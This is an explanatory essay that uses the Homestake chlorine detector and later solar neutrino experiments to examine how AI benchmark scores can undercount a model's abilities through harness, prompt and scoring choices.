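# Can one benchmark undercount an AI model as the Homestake detector undercounted solar neutrinos?

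## What a detector and a benchmark each measure

The solar neutrino problem was a gap between the number of neutrinos that physicists expected from the Sun, based on theory, and the number that detectors on Earth recorded. It began in the late 1960s, when a tank of chlorine-rich fluid in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota registered about a third of the expected number. It ended in 2001 and 2002, when the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed that the missing neutrinos had arrived in a form that chlorine does not respond to. AI models also sometimes score lower on a test than testers expected from theory or other evidence, then score much higher when someone asks the same questions in another way. Whether the two cases are alike in other ways depends on what exactly a detector and an AI test each measure.

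### Neutrinos and their flavours

A neutrino is a fundamental particle with no electric charge and very little mass. It responds only to gravity and the weak interaction, the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay, so it almost always passes straight through ordinary matter. About a hundred billion neutrinos from the Sun cross every square centimetre of the Earth each second, according to *Solar Neutrinos* by John Bahcall, the astrophysicist who calculated how many the Homestake detector should have found.

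Neutrinos come in three kinds, or flavours: electron, muon and tau. Each is named after the charged particle that accompanies it in weak reactions, and the muon and tau are heavier relatives of the electron. Flavour matters because a detector can register only what a neutrino leaves behind. An electron neutrino can turn a chlorine nucleus into an argon nucleus and release an electron. A muon neutrino would have to release a muon, and solar neutrinos carry far too little energy for that.

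The same arithmetic of energy governs what the Sun produces. Its core fuses hydrogen into helium, and the overall reaction is:

4 protons → 1 helium nucleus + 2 positrons + 2 electron neutrinos + about 25 MeV of energy

Two of the four protons become neutrons, and each of these changes releases a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and an electron neutrino. Making a muon neutrino would also require making a muon or its antiparticle, which takes about 106 MeV, roughly four times the energy the whole process releases. The Sun therefore makes only electron neutrinos, as *Solar neutrinos*, a public guide from the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab, confirms. A detector that responds only to electron neutrinos was a sensible way to count all the Sun's neutrinos, provided none changed type on the way.

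### Benchmarks, harnesses and elicitation

A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and work through problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tasks may be mathematics problems with known answers, or software faults with tests that check the repair. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

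A model takes a benchmark through a harness, the software that gives it the task, keeps or discards the history of what it has done so far, and carries out its actions, for example by running code it has written. The tester also sets an inference budget, which limits how much computation the model may use. Choices like these, which include prompts, tools, settings, budget and sometimes further training, are called elicitation when they aim to bring out what a model can do. Physicists call the different reactions in a detector channels, and the term can reasonably be applied to a language model, where a channel is one particular way of asking a question and collecting the answer.

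Suppose a ten-year-old who has just moved from Lisbon to London takes an arithmetic test of twenty word problems in English and gets six right. The next day a teacher reads out twenty equally difficult problems in Portuguese, and the child gets eighteen right. The child is equally good at arithmetic on both days, but the English test measured that skill only on the problems the child could understand.

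AI researchers disagree about what they are trying to measure, whereas solar physicists in the 1970s agreed on what it would mean to count neutrinos. *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a workshop held there on this problem. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist and one of the organisers, argued that AI needs a measurement science comparable to those of physics and the learning sciences, and that none yet exists. Another organiser, Angelina Wang, said that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well, but not the underlying traits. When participants stood in different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with a series of provocative statements, there was almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system.

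### Source, path and receiver

The philosopher Dudley Shapere used the solar neutrino experiment to ask what scientists mean by observing something that nobody can see. Philosophers had tied observation to perception, while astrophysicists talked of observing the centre of the Sun. In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, Shapere (1982) set out to show how and why the scientists' usage had moved away from the philosophers'. On his definition, which Nola (1986) reproduces in *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge*, scientists directly observe an object if an appropriate receptor receives information from it and that information arrives "without interference".

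To apply both conditions, scientists need three theories from physics. Here, the theory of the source covers the nuclear reactions in the Sun and the number of neutrinos they emit. The theory of the transmission, or path, covers whatever may happen to the neutrinos between the Sun's core and the mine. The theory of the receptor, or receiver, covers how chlorine captures a neutrino and how the resulting argon gets out of the tank and into a counter.

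Neutrinos suited Shapere's purpose better than light because they leave the Sun's core at once and arrive about eight minutes later, whereas photons bounce around inside the Sun for a very long time before they escape. The example now looks odd, however, because the deficit turned out to arise in transmission. Hardly anything had stopped the neutrinos, but about two thirds of those in the energy range that Sudbury could study had changed flavour before they reached the detector. In his Nobel lecture, *The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory*, McDonald (2015), who directed that experiment, recalls the explanations that were open when the deficit first appeared. The experiment could have been wrong (the receiver), the theory of the Sun could have been wrong (the source), or electron neutrinos could have been turning into another flavour in flight (the path), as the physicists Gribov and Pontecorvo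 proposed at the time.

Nola illustrates the scheme with a petrol gauge. The petrol in the tank is the source, a float and an electrical circuit carry the information, and the dial receives it. A driver who sees the needle at zero may conclude that the tank is empty only if the battery has charge, the float moves freely and the ignition is on. Most drivers never think of these conditions. They rely on the statement that if the needle shows zero in normal conditions, the tank is empty. Everyday experience is enough to justify that statement, but justifying the equivalent statement for a neutrino detector takes a good deal of physics and chemistry. A doubt about any part of that theory is therefore a doubt about the observation.

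A benchmark fits the same scheme, at least at first sight:

| | Solar neutrinos | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The Sun's core | The model |
| Path | The journey from the core to the detector | Prompt, harness, inference budget and answer format |
| Receiver | Chlorine tank, argon extraction and counter | The scorer: an answer key, a test program, a person or another model |

A reader of a benchmark score relies on roughly this conditional: if the model solved 30 per cent of the tasks in normal conditions, it can do about 30 per cent of tasks of this kind. The conditional fails on the path from model to scorer if the harness throws away the model's notes between steps or the budget runs out halfway through a calculation. A scorer that rejects "one half" because the key has "0.5" makes it fail at the receiver.

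Applying Shapere's scheme to software is a proposal that has to be tested on actual cases, since he was not writing about software. One difficulty is that the Sun emits neutrinos whether or not anyone has built a detector, whereas a model computes nothing until it receives a prompt, and what it then computes depends on the prompt. Changing the harness may therefore change the source as well as the path. A model that can run code and read the result is arguably a more able system, rather than the same system seen more clearly. Testers have to decide where the source ends and the path begins, and two careful testers may decide differently.

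The scheme also does not specify which stage a reading is about. *A Causal-Pluralist Metatheory of Observation* (Pessoa, 2019) builds on Shapere and allows any link in the chain to be the object of study. Someone who watches a lunar eclipse observes the Moon or, by attending to the reddish light, the Earth's atmosphere. Similarly, a tester who runs one model through two harnesses learns something about the harnesses.

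### One reading, two unknowns

Shapere's condition is all or nothing, since information either arrives without interference or it does not. A later reply, *Shapere on Observation*, objects that the examples in the 1982 paper are matters of probability while the analysis is absolute, and that only the amount of alteration to the information could plausibly support such an analysis. For measurement an amount is in any case more useful than a yes or no. It allows the whole chain to go into one line:

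reading = sensitivity × fraction arriving in detectable form × total

or, for short, R = s × f × N.

A chlorine atom captures neutrinos at a rate equal to the flux (how many cross each square centimetre per second) multiplied by the cross-section (the atom's effective target area). Physicists measure this rate in solar neutrino units, or SNU, where one SNU is one capture per second for every 10^36 target atoms. In the neutrino case, N is the total flux of neutrinos from the Sun, f is the fraction that arrive as electron neutrinos, and s combines the cross-section with the efficiency of the apparatus. A full calculation adds up the contributions at different energies, because the cross-section varies with energy, but it has the same structure.

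Experimenters can narrow down the apparatus's share of s by calibration, which means feeding the instrument a known amount and checking that it reads that amount. Bahcall notes that such experiments at Homestake showed that the extraction recovered more than 90 per cent of the argon produced in the tank. But calibration doesn't determine f or N, and only their product affects the reading. Suppose that R divided by s is a third of the expected total. The Sun might make the full number, with a third arriving as electron neutrinos. It might also make only a third, all of which arrive unchanged, or two thirds, of which half arrive unchanged. The tank would record the same thing in each case. Running it for another decade would measure the product more precisely but would not separate the factors, and neither would adding a second tank of chlorine.

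What does help is a channel with different sensitivities. Write E for the electron neutrinos that arrive and X for the muon and tau neutrinos that arrive, so that N = E + X and f = E/N. A channel that responds to E with sensitivity a, and to X with sensitivity b, gives the reading

R = aE + bX

Two such channels that observe neutrinos of the same energies determine both E and X unless a₁b₂ = a₂b₁, meaning that both are sensitive to the two groups in the same proportion. For chlorine, and for every other detector that captures only electron neutrinos, b is zero, so no number of such detectors can measure X. The Sudbury detector used one reaction with b = 0 and another with a = b. McDonald explains that comparing the two could show whether neutrinos were changing flavour, without relying on calculations of how many the Sun emits.

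The child's arithmetic test has the same form. With accurate marking (s = 1), we would expect six right answers from a child who can solve six of the problems and understands the English in all of them, but also from a child who can solve eighteen and misses two thirds of those because of the wording. The Portuguese test distinguishes the two cases because it requires no English.

Nuclear physics supplies a cross-section, but no theory supplies the sensitivity of a prompt for a language model, and N may not be a single number. A higher score from a second channel, on equally difficult tasks with equally sound scoring, is good evidence that the first channel missed something, but it doesn't show how much both still miss. Scores can also be too high, because lucky guesses and answers memorised during training raise them, much as cosmic rays and stray radioactive decays add counts in a detector.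 A complete equation for either instrument therefore needs a term for this background, which physicists measure and subtract.

### A correct count and a wrong inference

The teacher who marked the English paper was right to count six. The mistake would be to tell the parents, from that count, that their child can do less than a third of the year's arithmetic. A channel can count correctly while the inference from its count to the total is wrong.

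The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indications, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a multiple-choice questionnaire, from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object being measured. Inferring an outcome from indications depends on assumptions about the object, the instrument and the surroundings, so the same indications can support different outcomes under different assumptions.

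Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who visited the Homestake experiment and spent several days in discussion with the experimenters, points out in *Observer la nature, ou observer les instruments* that they could equally well have reported points on a graph, argon-37 nuclei or solar neutrinos. Each report requires more assumptions than the one before. To report points, they only had to tell one from the next. To report argon, they had to trust the extraction, the counter and the separation of signal from background. To report solar neutrinos, they also had to rely on assumptions about the Sun's core and the neutrinos' whole journey from there to the mine. The published papers did vary in what they reported. One gave the number of argon atoms formed per day, and another gave a limit on captures per chlorine atom. Nearly all of this held up in later physics, since the argon was real and so was the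 shortage of electron neutrinos. The inference that failed was the one from the electron neutrinos that arrived to the neutrinos that the Sun had made.

A benchmark score supports a similar series of claims, each of which assumes more than the one before: the scorer matched 30 of 100 answers to the key; the model solved 30 of the 100 tasks with that harness and budget; it can solve about 30 per cent of tasks of this kind; and it is poor at reasoning. Someone who doubts the later claims should begin by auditing the scorer, but the audit tests only s. The scorer can be accurate while the claim about what the model can do is false. The audit might also show that wrongly rejected answers account for the entire deficit, in which case there is no hidden ability left to look for.

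## The Homestake chlorine detector, 1967 to 1998

Raymond Davis, the chemist who built the Homestake detector, detected neutrinos indirectly, through the argon atoms they made in a large tank of dry-cleaning fluid. Every two or three months he flushed out the tank and looked for the atoms made since the last time, about twenty on average. He found roughly a third of the predicted number. That fraction hardly changed in three decades, while he and his colleagues checked nearly every step of the procedure for faults.

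### From chlorine to argon

The detector used a single reaction:

electron neutrino + chlorine-37 → argon-37 + electron

Chlorine-37 makes up about a quarter of natural chlorine. When its nucleus absorbs an electron neutrino, one of its neutrons turns into a proton and the atom becomes argon-37. In 1946, Pontecorvo proposed using this reaction to detect neutrinos. Argon suits the method because it is a noble gas and does not bond with the liquid around it, so a stream of helium can sweep it out. Argon-37 is also radioactive, with a half-life of 35 days, which is long enough for atoms to build up in a tank and short enough for a counter to register their decays.

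The neutrino must bring at least 0.814 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy), and most solar neutrinos bring less. Davis (2003), in *Nobel Lecture*, gives the energies of the main groups:

| Neutrinos | How the Sun makes them | Energy (MeV) | Can chlorine-37 capture them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pp | Two protons fuse | Up to 0.42 | No |
| pep | Two protons and an electron fuse | 1.44 | Yes |
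| Beryllium-7 | Beryllium-7 captures an electron | 0.38 or 0.86 | Only at 0.86 |
| Boron-8 | Boron-8 decays | Up to 14.1 | Yes, above the threshold |

Boron-8 neutrinos account for most of the detector's predicted captures, although only about two in every 10,000 completed fusion chains produce one, according to *The Evolution of Neutrino Astronomy*. At a seminar in Copenhagen in 1963, the physicist Ben Mottelson asked Bahcall whether a neutrino might leave the argon nucleus in an excited state. Energetic neutrinos do this very readily, and Bahcall's new calculation raised the expected capture rate for boron-8 neutrinos about twentyfold. Without that result, Davis would have had little reason to build the tank.

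Muon and tau neutrinos from the Sun make no argon, because even the most energetic boron-8 neutrinos, at about 14 MeV, fall far short of the 106 MeV needed to create a muon or the 1,777 MeV needed to create a tau. Cleveland, Daily and colleagues explain in *Results from the Homestake Solar Neutrino Observatory* (about 1991) that their tank would therefore miss neutrinos that had changed flavour inside the Sun.

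The prediction accounted for only one of these two limits. Bahcall allowed for the energy threshold by adding up only the neutrinos that chlorine could capture, but he made no allowance for flavour because he assumed that the Sun's electron neutrinos stay electron neutrinos. Davis knew that chlorine could miss a whole class of particle. In the 1950s he had placed tanks at a reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina. Reactors emit antineutrinos, and he found a capture rate at least twenty times lower than if neutrinos and antineutrinos were the same.

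The Homestake tank stood 1,478 metres underground and held 378,000 litres of perchloroethylene, a fluid whose molecules each contain four chlorine atoms. The rock above shielded it from cosmic rays, which can also turn chlorine into argon, and water around the tank absorbed neutrons from the chamber walls. A run went as follows:

1. The team added a few tenths of a cubic centimetre of a stable form of argon, argon-36 or argon-38, as a "carrier" whose recovery they could measure.
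2. They left the tank alone for two or three months.
3. Pumps then drove the liquid through 40 nozzles that sucked in helium and mixed it with the fluid. About 20 hours of this removed some 95 per cent of the argon.
4. The helium flowed through a condenser, which froze out the perchloroethylene vapour, and through a charcoal trap at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which held the argon.
5. The team warmed the trap, purified the argon and put it into a proportional counter, a gas-filled tube smaller than a fingertip that gives an electrical pulse when an atom inside it decays.
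6. They recorded pulses for about a year. A computer fit then split them into a part that halved every 35 days, which was argon-37, and a constant background.

### A third of the prediction

Davis had planned for a much larger signal. In January 1964 Bahcall predicted 40 ± 20 SNU, and Davis sized the tank expecting 4 to 11 argon atoms a day. Better nuclear data then lowered the prediction. In August 1967 Davis wrote about his first good run to William Fowler, the nuclear physicist who had encouraged the experiment. Argon from the tank had given 16 ± 4 counts in about 40 days, and the counter's background alone would have given 14 ± 4, so the run showed no clear signal from the sun. Davis added that the team was ready for another sample.

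Davis published his first results in 1968 and could report only an upper limit of 3 SNU. Bahcall's prediction, published alongside, was 7.5 ± 3 SNU. The disagreement was not yet overwhelming, because the prediction had a large error and had fallen by a factor of five in four years.

To turn the limit into a measurement, Davis had to tell argon decays from stray electrons in the counter. At the Caltech swimming pool in 1968, another physicist suggested that he time the pulses, according to his long-time colleague Kenneth Lande. An argon-37 decay releases its energy at one spot, so its pulse rises faster than that of a stray electron, which leaves energy along its track across the counter. Circuits that measured the rise time cut the background to about one count a month, and a small but definite signal appeared. By 1975, Lande (2018) writes in *Raymond Davis Jr*, the team had collected enough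 decays to see their number fall in line with argon-37's lifetime.

The final result combined 108 runs from 1970 to 1994, and the team published it in 1998. The rate was 2.56 ± 0.16 (statistical) ± 0.16 (systematic) SNU, where the statistical error comes from the small number of atoms and the systematic error from uncertainty about the apparatus and the background. By 2001 the prediction was 7.6 SNU. With 2.1 × 10^30 chlorine-37 atoms in the tank and 86,400 seconds in a day, these rates become:

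2.56 × 10^-36 × 2.1 × 10^30 × 86,400 ≈ 0.46 argon atoms a day (measured)

7.6 × 10^-36 × 2.1 × 10^30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 argon atoms a day (predicted)

The experimenters' figure is slightly higher, at 0.48 atoms a day, because they put the number of chlorine-37 atoms at 2.17 × 10^30. Argon-37 decays as it accumulates, so the amount in the tank levels off at about 23 atoms (0.46 × 35 / ln 2), where decay balances production. The Nobel Prize's *Raymond Davis Jr. Nobel Lecture* page gives the total catch over 25 years as about 2,200.

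Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the measured and predicted rates. Bahcall compared a measurement of 2.56 ± 0.23 SNU with a prediction of 7.7 SNU, which had a lower error of 1.0 SNU. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 5.1 SNU is about five times the combined uncertainty. Nearly all of that uncertainty came from the prediction, so running the detector for more years would have done little to make the disagreement more significant.

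### Tests of the tank and the counters

The experiment depended on finding twenty atoms in 600 tonnes of fluid, and most of the early suspicion fell on the extraction. The team checked it at every run by measuring how much of the carrier gas they recovered, which averaged 94 per cent. They also alternated argon-36 with argon-38 as the carrier, so that any gas left behind from one run would show up in the next, and found the few per cent they expected.

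However, the carrier gas and the helium might both have missed the same part of the tank. Davis had kept records from the first filling, when the fluid arrived with air dissolved evenly throughout it. As he purged the fluid, the amount of gas that came out fell along a single exponential curve. A poorly swept region would have released its gas more slowly and added a second slope.

A subtler worry was that a newly made argon atom might stay stuck in the remains of its molecule. Carrier gas could not test for this, because its atoms had never belonged to a molecule. Davis therefore made perchloroethylene containing chlorine-36, a radioactive form that decays into argon-36 with about the same small recoil as a neutrino capture gives. The team measured the recovered argon-36 by turning it into argon-37 in a reactor. Lande reports a yield of 100 ± 3 per cent in *The Homestake Chlorine Solar Neutrino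 Detection Experiment in Three Parts*.

Davis also made argon-37 in the big tank. He lowered a plutonium-beryllium neutron source down a tube to the centre. The neutrons knocked protons out of chlorine nuclei, and some of those protons converted chlorine-37 into argon-37. The amount he extracted agreed with the amount he calculated from the source's strength. In an earlier test with a radium-beryllium source, successive helium purges had removed the argon-37 at about the same rate as the carrier gas.

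None of these tests used neutrinos. Davis considered a zinc-65 source, which emits neutrinos of a single known energy, but the reactor at Oak Ridge could not make one strong enough. Physicists later partly checked the capture reaction using neutrinos from an accelerator at Los Alamos. Even a perfect zinc source would have supplied only electron neutrinos, the flavour the detector was built to catch. All this work determined only s, the sensitivity, in the equation R = s × f × N.

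The counts also included argon that neutrinos had not made. Cosmic-ray muons penetrate deep into rock and knock protons loose in the fluid, and these protons can also convert chlorine-37 to argon. To estimate this background, Davis exposed small portable tanks at shallower levels of the mine, where muons are more common, and extrapolated to the depth of the detector. *Report on the Homestake Chlorine Solar Neutrino Experiment* (Davis, Lande and colleagues, 1990) gives a measured rate of 0.518 ± 0.036 argon atoms a day for 1970 to 1988. It subtracts 0.08 ± 0.03 for muons and attributes the remaining 0.438 to neutrinos, which comes to 2.33 ± 0.25 SNU.

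This correction remained the largest source of error to the end, because the expected signal had shrunk since the planning stage while the muon background stayed the same. A separate measurement with potassium hydroxide, which the team carried to the full depth of the mine, gave a preliminary value of about 0.05 atoms a day. The correction cannot explain the shortfall, because even without it the 1990 rate would be about 2.75 SNU, little more than a third of the predicted 7.6.

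### Tests of the solar model

Astrophysicists predict the Sun's neutrino output with the standard solar model, which calculates the temperature, pressure and composition at each depth. The model uses reaction rates from laboratory measurements and nuclear theory, and it must reproduce the Sun as it is today. The chlorine detector mainly tested the model's prediction for boron-8 neutrinos. Their output rises roughly as the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre, so a core about 4 per cent cooler would emit only a third as many. It seemed reasonable to suspect a temperature error of that size, because nobody could observe the core directly.

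Bahcall spent decades revising the reaction rates and capture probabilities used in the prediction as new measurements came in. After 1968 the prediction stayed near 8 SNU. Other theorists tried to see how far they could lower it, and the most extreme attempts reduced it by almost a factor of two, which was not enough to match the Homestake measurement.

The best independent test came from helioseismology, the study of the Sun's vibrations. Sound waves travel through the Sun and make its surface rise and fall, and their frequencies show how fast sound moves at each depth. That speed is proportional to the square root of the ratio of temperature to the average mass of the gas particles. If the core were 4 per cent cooler with the same composition, sound would travel about 2 per cent more slowly there. Bahcall, Pinsonneault and colleagues, in *Are Standard Solar Models Reliable?*, compared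 the measured speeds with those in their model, which they had not adjusted to fit, and found agreement to better than 0.2 per cent over nearly the whole Sun.

Bahcall's group also considered models altered to produce fewer neutrinos. In one, material in the core mixed, and in another, they switched off the reaction between helium-3 and helium-4 that leads to beryllium-7 and boron-8. *Helioseismology and solar neutrinos* (2018) recounts that both fitted the Sun's vibrations much worse than the standard model did. *Solar Models* later put the average disagreement at 0.10 per cent for the standard model and about a hundred times that for a model that could greatly reduce the deficit.

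These results left little room for a cooler or well-mixed core. They were a weaker test of the rate at which beryllium-7 captures protons to become boron-8. This reaction is so rare that it hardly affects the Sun's structure, so an error in its rate would change the neutrino prediction but not the sound speeds. Bahcall had to rely on laboratory measurements for that rate. Even so, by the late 1990s he was convinced that no error in the solar models was large enough to matter much.

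### Explanations on the way from the Sun

For years the two sides doubted each other's work. Sanford Lab, which now occupies the mine, quotes a recollection that Davis at first thought the solar model was wrong, while many physicists thought his experiment was. Fewer people looked for an explanation in the neutrinos themselves. One idea, that they decayed in flight, failed in 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star outside our galaxy reached detectors on Earth after travelling billions of times farther than those from the Sun.

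Gribov and Pontecorvo made the proposal that turned out to be right in 1969, a year after the first Homestake results. They suggested that neutrinos oscillate, which means that their flavour changes back and forth as they travel. In quantum mechanics an electron neutrino can be a blend of states with slightly different masses. The states drift out of step along the way, so the blend that arrives may act partly as a muon neutrino. With two flavours, the probability that an electron neutrino is still one after a distance L is:

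P = 1 − sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L / E)

Here θ is the mixing angle, which sets how strongly the states mix, and Δm² is the difference between the squares of their masses. Δm² is in squared electronvolts, L is in metres, and E, the neutrino's energy, is in MeV. Over a long enough distance, neutrinos of different energies reach different points in the cycle, so the last factor averages to one half. This gives P = 1 − ½ sin²(2θ), which is at least one half.

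Lande recalls that most physicists dismissed oscillation partly because it could reduce the signal only by a factor of two, and Davis was missing a factor of three. Nobody yet knew of a third flavour, which allows the average signal to drop as low as one third of the prediction. Even a factor of two required the largest possible mixing. Quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, were already known to mix, but only slightly, and a similar angle for neutrinos would have removed about a tenth of the signal. Oscillation also required neutrinos to have mass, whereas the usual theory gave them none, and no laboratory experiment had seen a neutrino change flavour. The only evidence for oscillation was Davis's low count, which an error of a few per cent in the Sun's central temperature seemed able to explain.

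In 1985 the Soviet physicists Mikheyev and Smirnov, building on work by the American Lincoln Wolfenstein, showed that oscillation could explain a deficit of two thirds or more, which removed the objection about size. Electron neutrinos interact with the Sun's electrons in a way that the other flavours do not, and the effect weakens as the neutrinos move outwards into thinner gas. At a certain density, the effect cancels the difference between the flavours, and a neutrino that passes through this region gradually enough can convert almost completely, even if the mixing angle is small. But Homestake was the only experiment with solar neutrino data until the late 1980s, when Kamiokande in Japan also began to report a deficit.

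### The sunspot cycle

For a time the Homestake data seemed to contain a second anomaly. Davis, Cleveland and Rowley, in *Variations in the Solar Neutrino Flux*, reported that between 1977 and 1985 the capture rate had fallen when solar activity rose. Their 1990 report gave rates of 4.1 ± 0.9 SNU in 1977, when the Sun was quiet, 0.4 ± 0.1 around the solar maximum of 1980, and 4.2 ± 0.7 from 1986 to 1988, when the Sun was quiet again.

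The Sun's core should not vary over eleven years, since changes there take millions of years. Theorists therefore looked again at what happens to neutrinos on their way to Earth. If neutrinos acted as tiny magnets, strong magnetic fields inside an active Sun could flip their spin and leave them in a state that chlorine cannot capture. Bahcall and the physicist William Press also found the link to the solar cycle in data up to 1989, in *Solar-cycle modulation of event rates in the chlorine solar neutrino experiment*. However, a sawtooth curve fitted the argon data better than the sunspot numbers did.

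The statistician Guenther Walther thought that the method of analysis was creating much of the apparent link between neutrinos and sunspots. Individual runs scattered widely, so several researchers had smoothed them with running averages, in which each point is the mean of a run and its neighbours. Neighbouring points then share most of their data, and a chance dip spreads into what looks like a trend. Standard correlation tests assume that points are independent and can fail badly when they are not. In *Absence of Correlation between the Solar Neutrino Flux and the Sunspot Number*, Walther compared real sunspot numbers with simulated random walks, which are series that drift by chance. With a common test, the two appeared correlated at the 1 per cent level in 77 per cent of the simulations. He also applied a suitable test to 108 Homestake runs and found that a link at least as strong as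 the observed one would arise by chance 10 to 16 per cent of the time. Earlier stretches of the data gave about 2 per cent, which he considered marginal.

Boger, Hahn and Cumming, in *Do Statistically Significant Correlations Exist between the Homestake Solar Neutrino Data*, traced the effect through the same runs. They used a coefficient that is zero for unrelated series and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. The raw data gave −0.105, and chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 14 per cent of the time. With seven-point running averages, the coefficient became −0.240 and the usual formula gave a probability of 0.6 per cent. But the formula assumed 108 independent points, and the averaging had left only about 20. The researchers then shuffled the argon data before averaging it, repeated this a million times, and found that the correct probability was 17 per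 cent. This is not evidence of a fault in the tank or the individual runs, though the runs were too imprecise to show a cycle.

Super-Kamiokande, a large water-tank detector in Japan that recorded far more events than Homestake, found no cycle either. Its yearly rates of boron-8 neutrinos from 1996 to 2018, nearly two solar cycles, fit a constant flux, according to *Solar neutrino measurements using the full data period of Super-Kamiokande-IV* (2023). *Solar Neutrino Flux Fluctuations Caused by Solar Gravity Modes* (2026) puts the link between Homestake's rates and the solar cycle at about one standard deviation, the size of an ordinary fluctuation, and notes that laboratory limits on the neutrino's magnetism nearly rule out the spin-flip explanation.

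## Kamiokande and the gallium detectors: more readings without a resolution

Until the late 1980s, physicists could blame the whole solar neutrino problem on the Homestake detector, a single tank of dry-cleaning fluid. Over the next decade, four more detectors in Japan, Russia and Italy also recorded fewer neutrinos than predicted. The shortfalls differed in size, which made the problem harder to solve by adjusting the model of the Sun.

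### Electron scattering in water

Kamiokande was a tank of 2,180 tonnes of water in a Japanese mine. Physicists built it to look for decaying protons, then refitted it in the 1980s to detect lower energies. When a solar neutrino strikes an electron in the water, the electron can recoil faster than light travels through water and give off a cone of light called Cherenkov radiation. Sensors around the tank recorded this light, and physicists worked out the electron's energy and direction from the light's timing and pattern. The electron travels in roughly the same direction as the neutrino, so events caused by solar neutrinos cluster along the line from the Sun. Physicists can't work out a neutrino's direction from the argon atoms in a chlorine tank. Kamiokande therefore gave the first direct evidence that the Sun emits neutrinos, as *Massive Neutrinos* (Caso, 1998) points out.

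Natural radioactivity also produces flashes in the water, mostly at low energies. To exclude these flashes, the experimenters counted only electrons above about 7 MeV, so they detected only the higher-energy boron-8 neutrinos. After 2,079 days of data, they reported a flux of 2.80 million boron-8 neutrinos per square centimetre per second. Super-Kamiokande, a 50,000-tonne tank in the same mine, started in April 1996 and soon measured a similar flux much more precisely.

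Neutrinos of every flavour can scatter electrons, but muon and tau neutrinos do so only about a sixth as often as electron neutrinos (Elliott and Robertson, 2026, *Gallium anomaly and solar neutrinos*). In the equation R = aE + bX, b is therefore about a/6. The published fluxes are calculated with X set to zero. If other flavours were arriving, the 2.80 million would be the electron neutrino flux plus about a sixth of the flux of the other flavours.

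### Gallium and the low-energy neutrinos

Gallium, unlike water and chlorine, responds to pp neutrinos, which make up most of the Sun's neutrino output. An electron neutrino above 0.233 MeV can turn gallium-71 into germanium-71, which is radioactive with a half-life of 11.4 days.

Two teams used this reaction. The Russian-American experiment SAGE, under a mountain in the Caucasus, held about 50 tonnes of gallium as a metal, which melts just above room temperature. Every month or so, the team stirred in hydrogen peroxide and hydrochloric acid. The metal broke up into fine droplets, and the germanium moved to their surfaces, where the acid dissolved it. GALLEX, at Gran Sasso in Italy, kept 30 tonnes of gallium in a solution of gallium chloride and bubbled nitrogen through it to carry the germanium out. Both teams then converted the germanium to a gas and counted its decays much as Davis had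 counted argon. Between November 1993 and June 1994, thieves stole two tonnes of SAGE's gallium in small quantities, and the team left that period out of its main result.

Gallium was appealing because its predicted rate hardly depended on the details of the solar model. Making one helium nucleus releases two neutrinos and 26.7 MeV, including the energy from positron annihilation. The amount of sunlight reaching Earth therefore implies about 64 billion neutrinos per square centimetre per second, a more precise figure than Bahcall's round hundred billion. Elliott, Gavrin and Haxton (2023), in *The Gallium Anomaly*, give 79 SNU as the lowest rate consistent with a steadily burning Sun and neutrinos that do not change on the way to Earth.

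*Measurement of the solar neutrino capture rate with gallium metal* (Abdurashitov, Gavrin and colleagues, 1999) reported 67.2 SNU from SAGE, about half the full prediction of 129. The table compares all five detectors with one edition of the standard solar model and combines the statistical and systematic errors. Fluxes are in millions of boron-8 neutrinos per square centimetre per second.

| Detector | Threshold (MeV) | Flavours | Measured | Predicted | Share |
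|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homestake | 0.814 | Electron only | 2.56 ± 0.23 SNU | 7.7 SNU | 33% |
| Kamiokande | 7 (electron's energy) | All, mostly electron | 2.80 ± 0.38 | 5.15 | 54% |
| Super-Kamiokande | 6.5, later 5 (electron's energy) | All, mostly electron | 2.44 ± 0.10 | 5.15 | 47% |
| SAGE | 0.233 | Electron only | 67.2 ± 8 SNU | 129 SNU | 52% |
| GALLEX | 0.233 | Electron only | 77.5 ± 8 SNU | 129 SNU | 60% |

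SAGE's rate was only one and a half standard errors below the 79 SNU minimum, which proved little. Ten years later the combined gallium result was 66.1 ± 3.1 SNU, about four standard errors below that minimum.

### Why no adjusted Sun fits

In 1990, before the gallium results were firm, Bahcall and the nuclear physicist Hans Bethe noticed that the results from the chlorine and water detectors were inconsistent. Conditions in the Sun can change how many boron-8 neutrinos it makes, but not how their energies are distributed, because the decay of the boron-8 nucleus sets that distribution. They reasoned that if nothing happens to the neutrinos on the way, a measurement of the high-energy boron-8 neutrinos in water gives the number that chlorine should capture.

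Bahcall (1994), in *How Many Solar Neutrino Experiments Are Wrong?*, did the sum with Kamiokande's flux at the time, 2.89 million, and chlorine's average cross-section for boron-8 neutrinos:

2.89 × 10^6 × 1.11 × 10^-42 = 3.21 × 10^-36 captures per atom per second, or 3.21 SNU

Homestake's rate from all neutrinos together was then 2.55 SNU. Subtracting the boron-8 part leaves −0.66 ± 0.52 SNU for everything else. A negative rate is impossible, but chance could explain this one, which is little more than one standard error below zero. But it is also nearly four standard errors below the expected 1.3 SNU, of which beryllium-7 neutrinos should have contributed 1.1 and pep neutrinos 0.2. With Super-Kamiokande's later flux of 2.44 million and Homestake's final rate, the remainder becomes −0.15 ± 0.27 SNU. This is closer to zero, but because the error is smaller, it is more than five standard errors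 below the expected value.

The gallium data led to the same conclusion. Bahcall took the average of the two experiments, 77 ± 10 SNU, and subtracted the 74 SNU that pp and pep neutrinos should produce. That left 3 ± 10 SNU for beryllium-7 and boron-8 neutrinos together, when beryllium-7 neutrinos alone should have produced 34 SNU.

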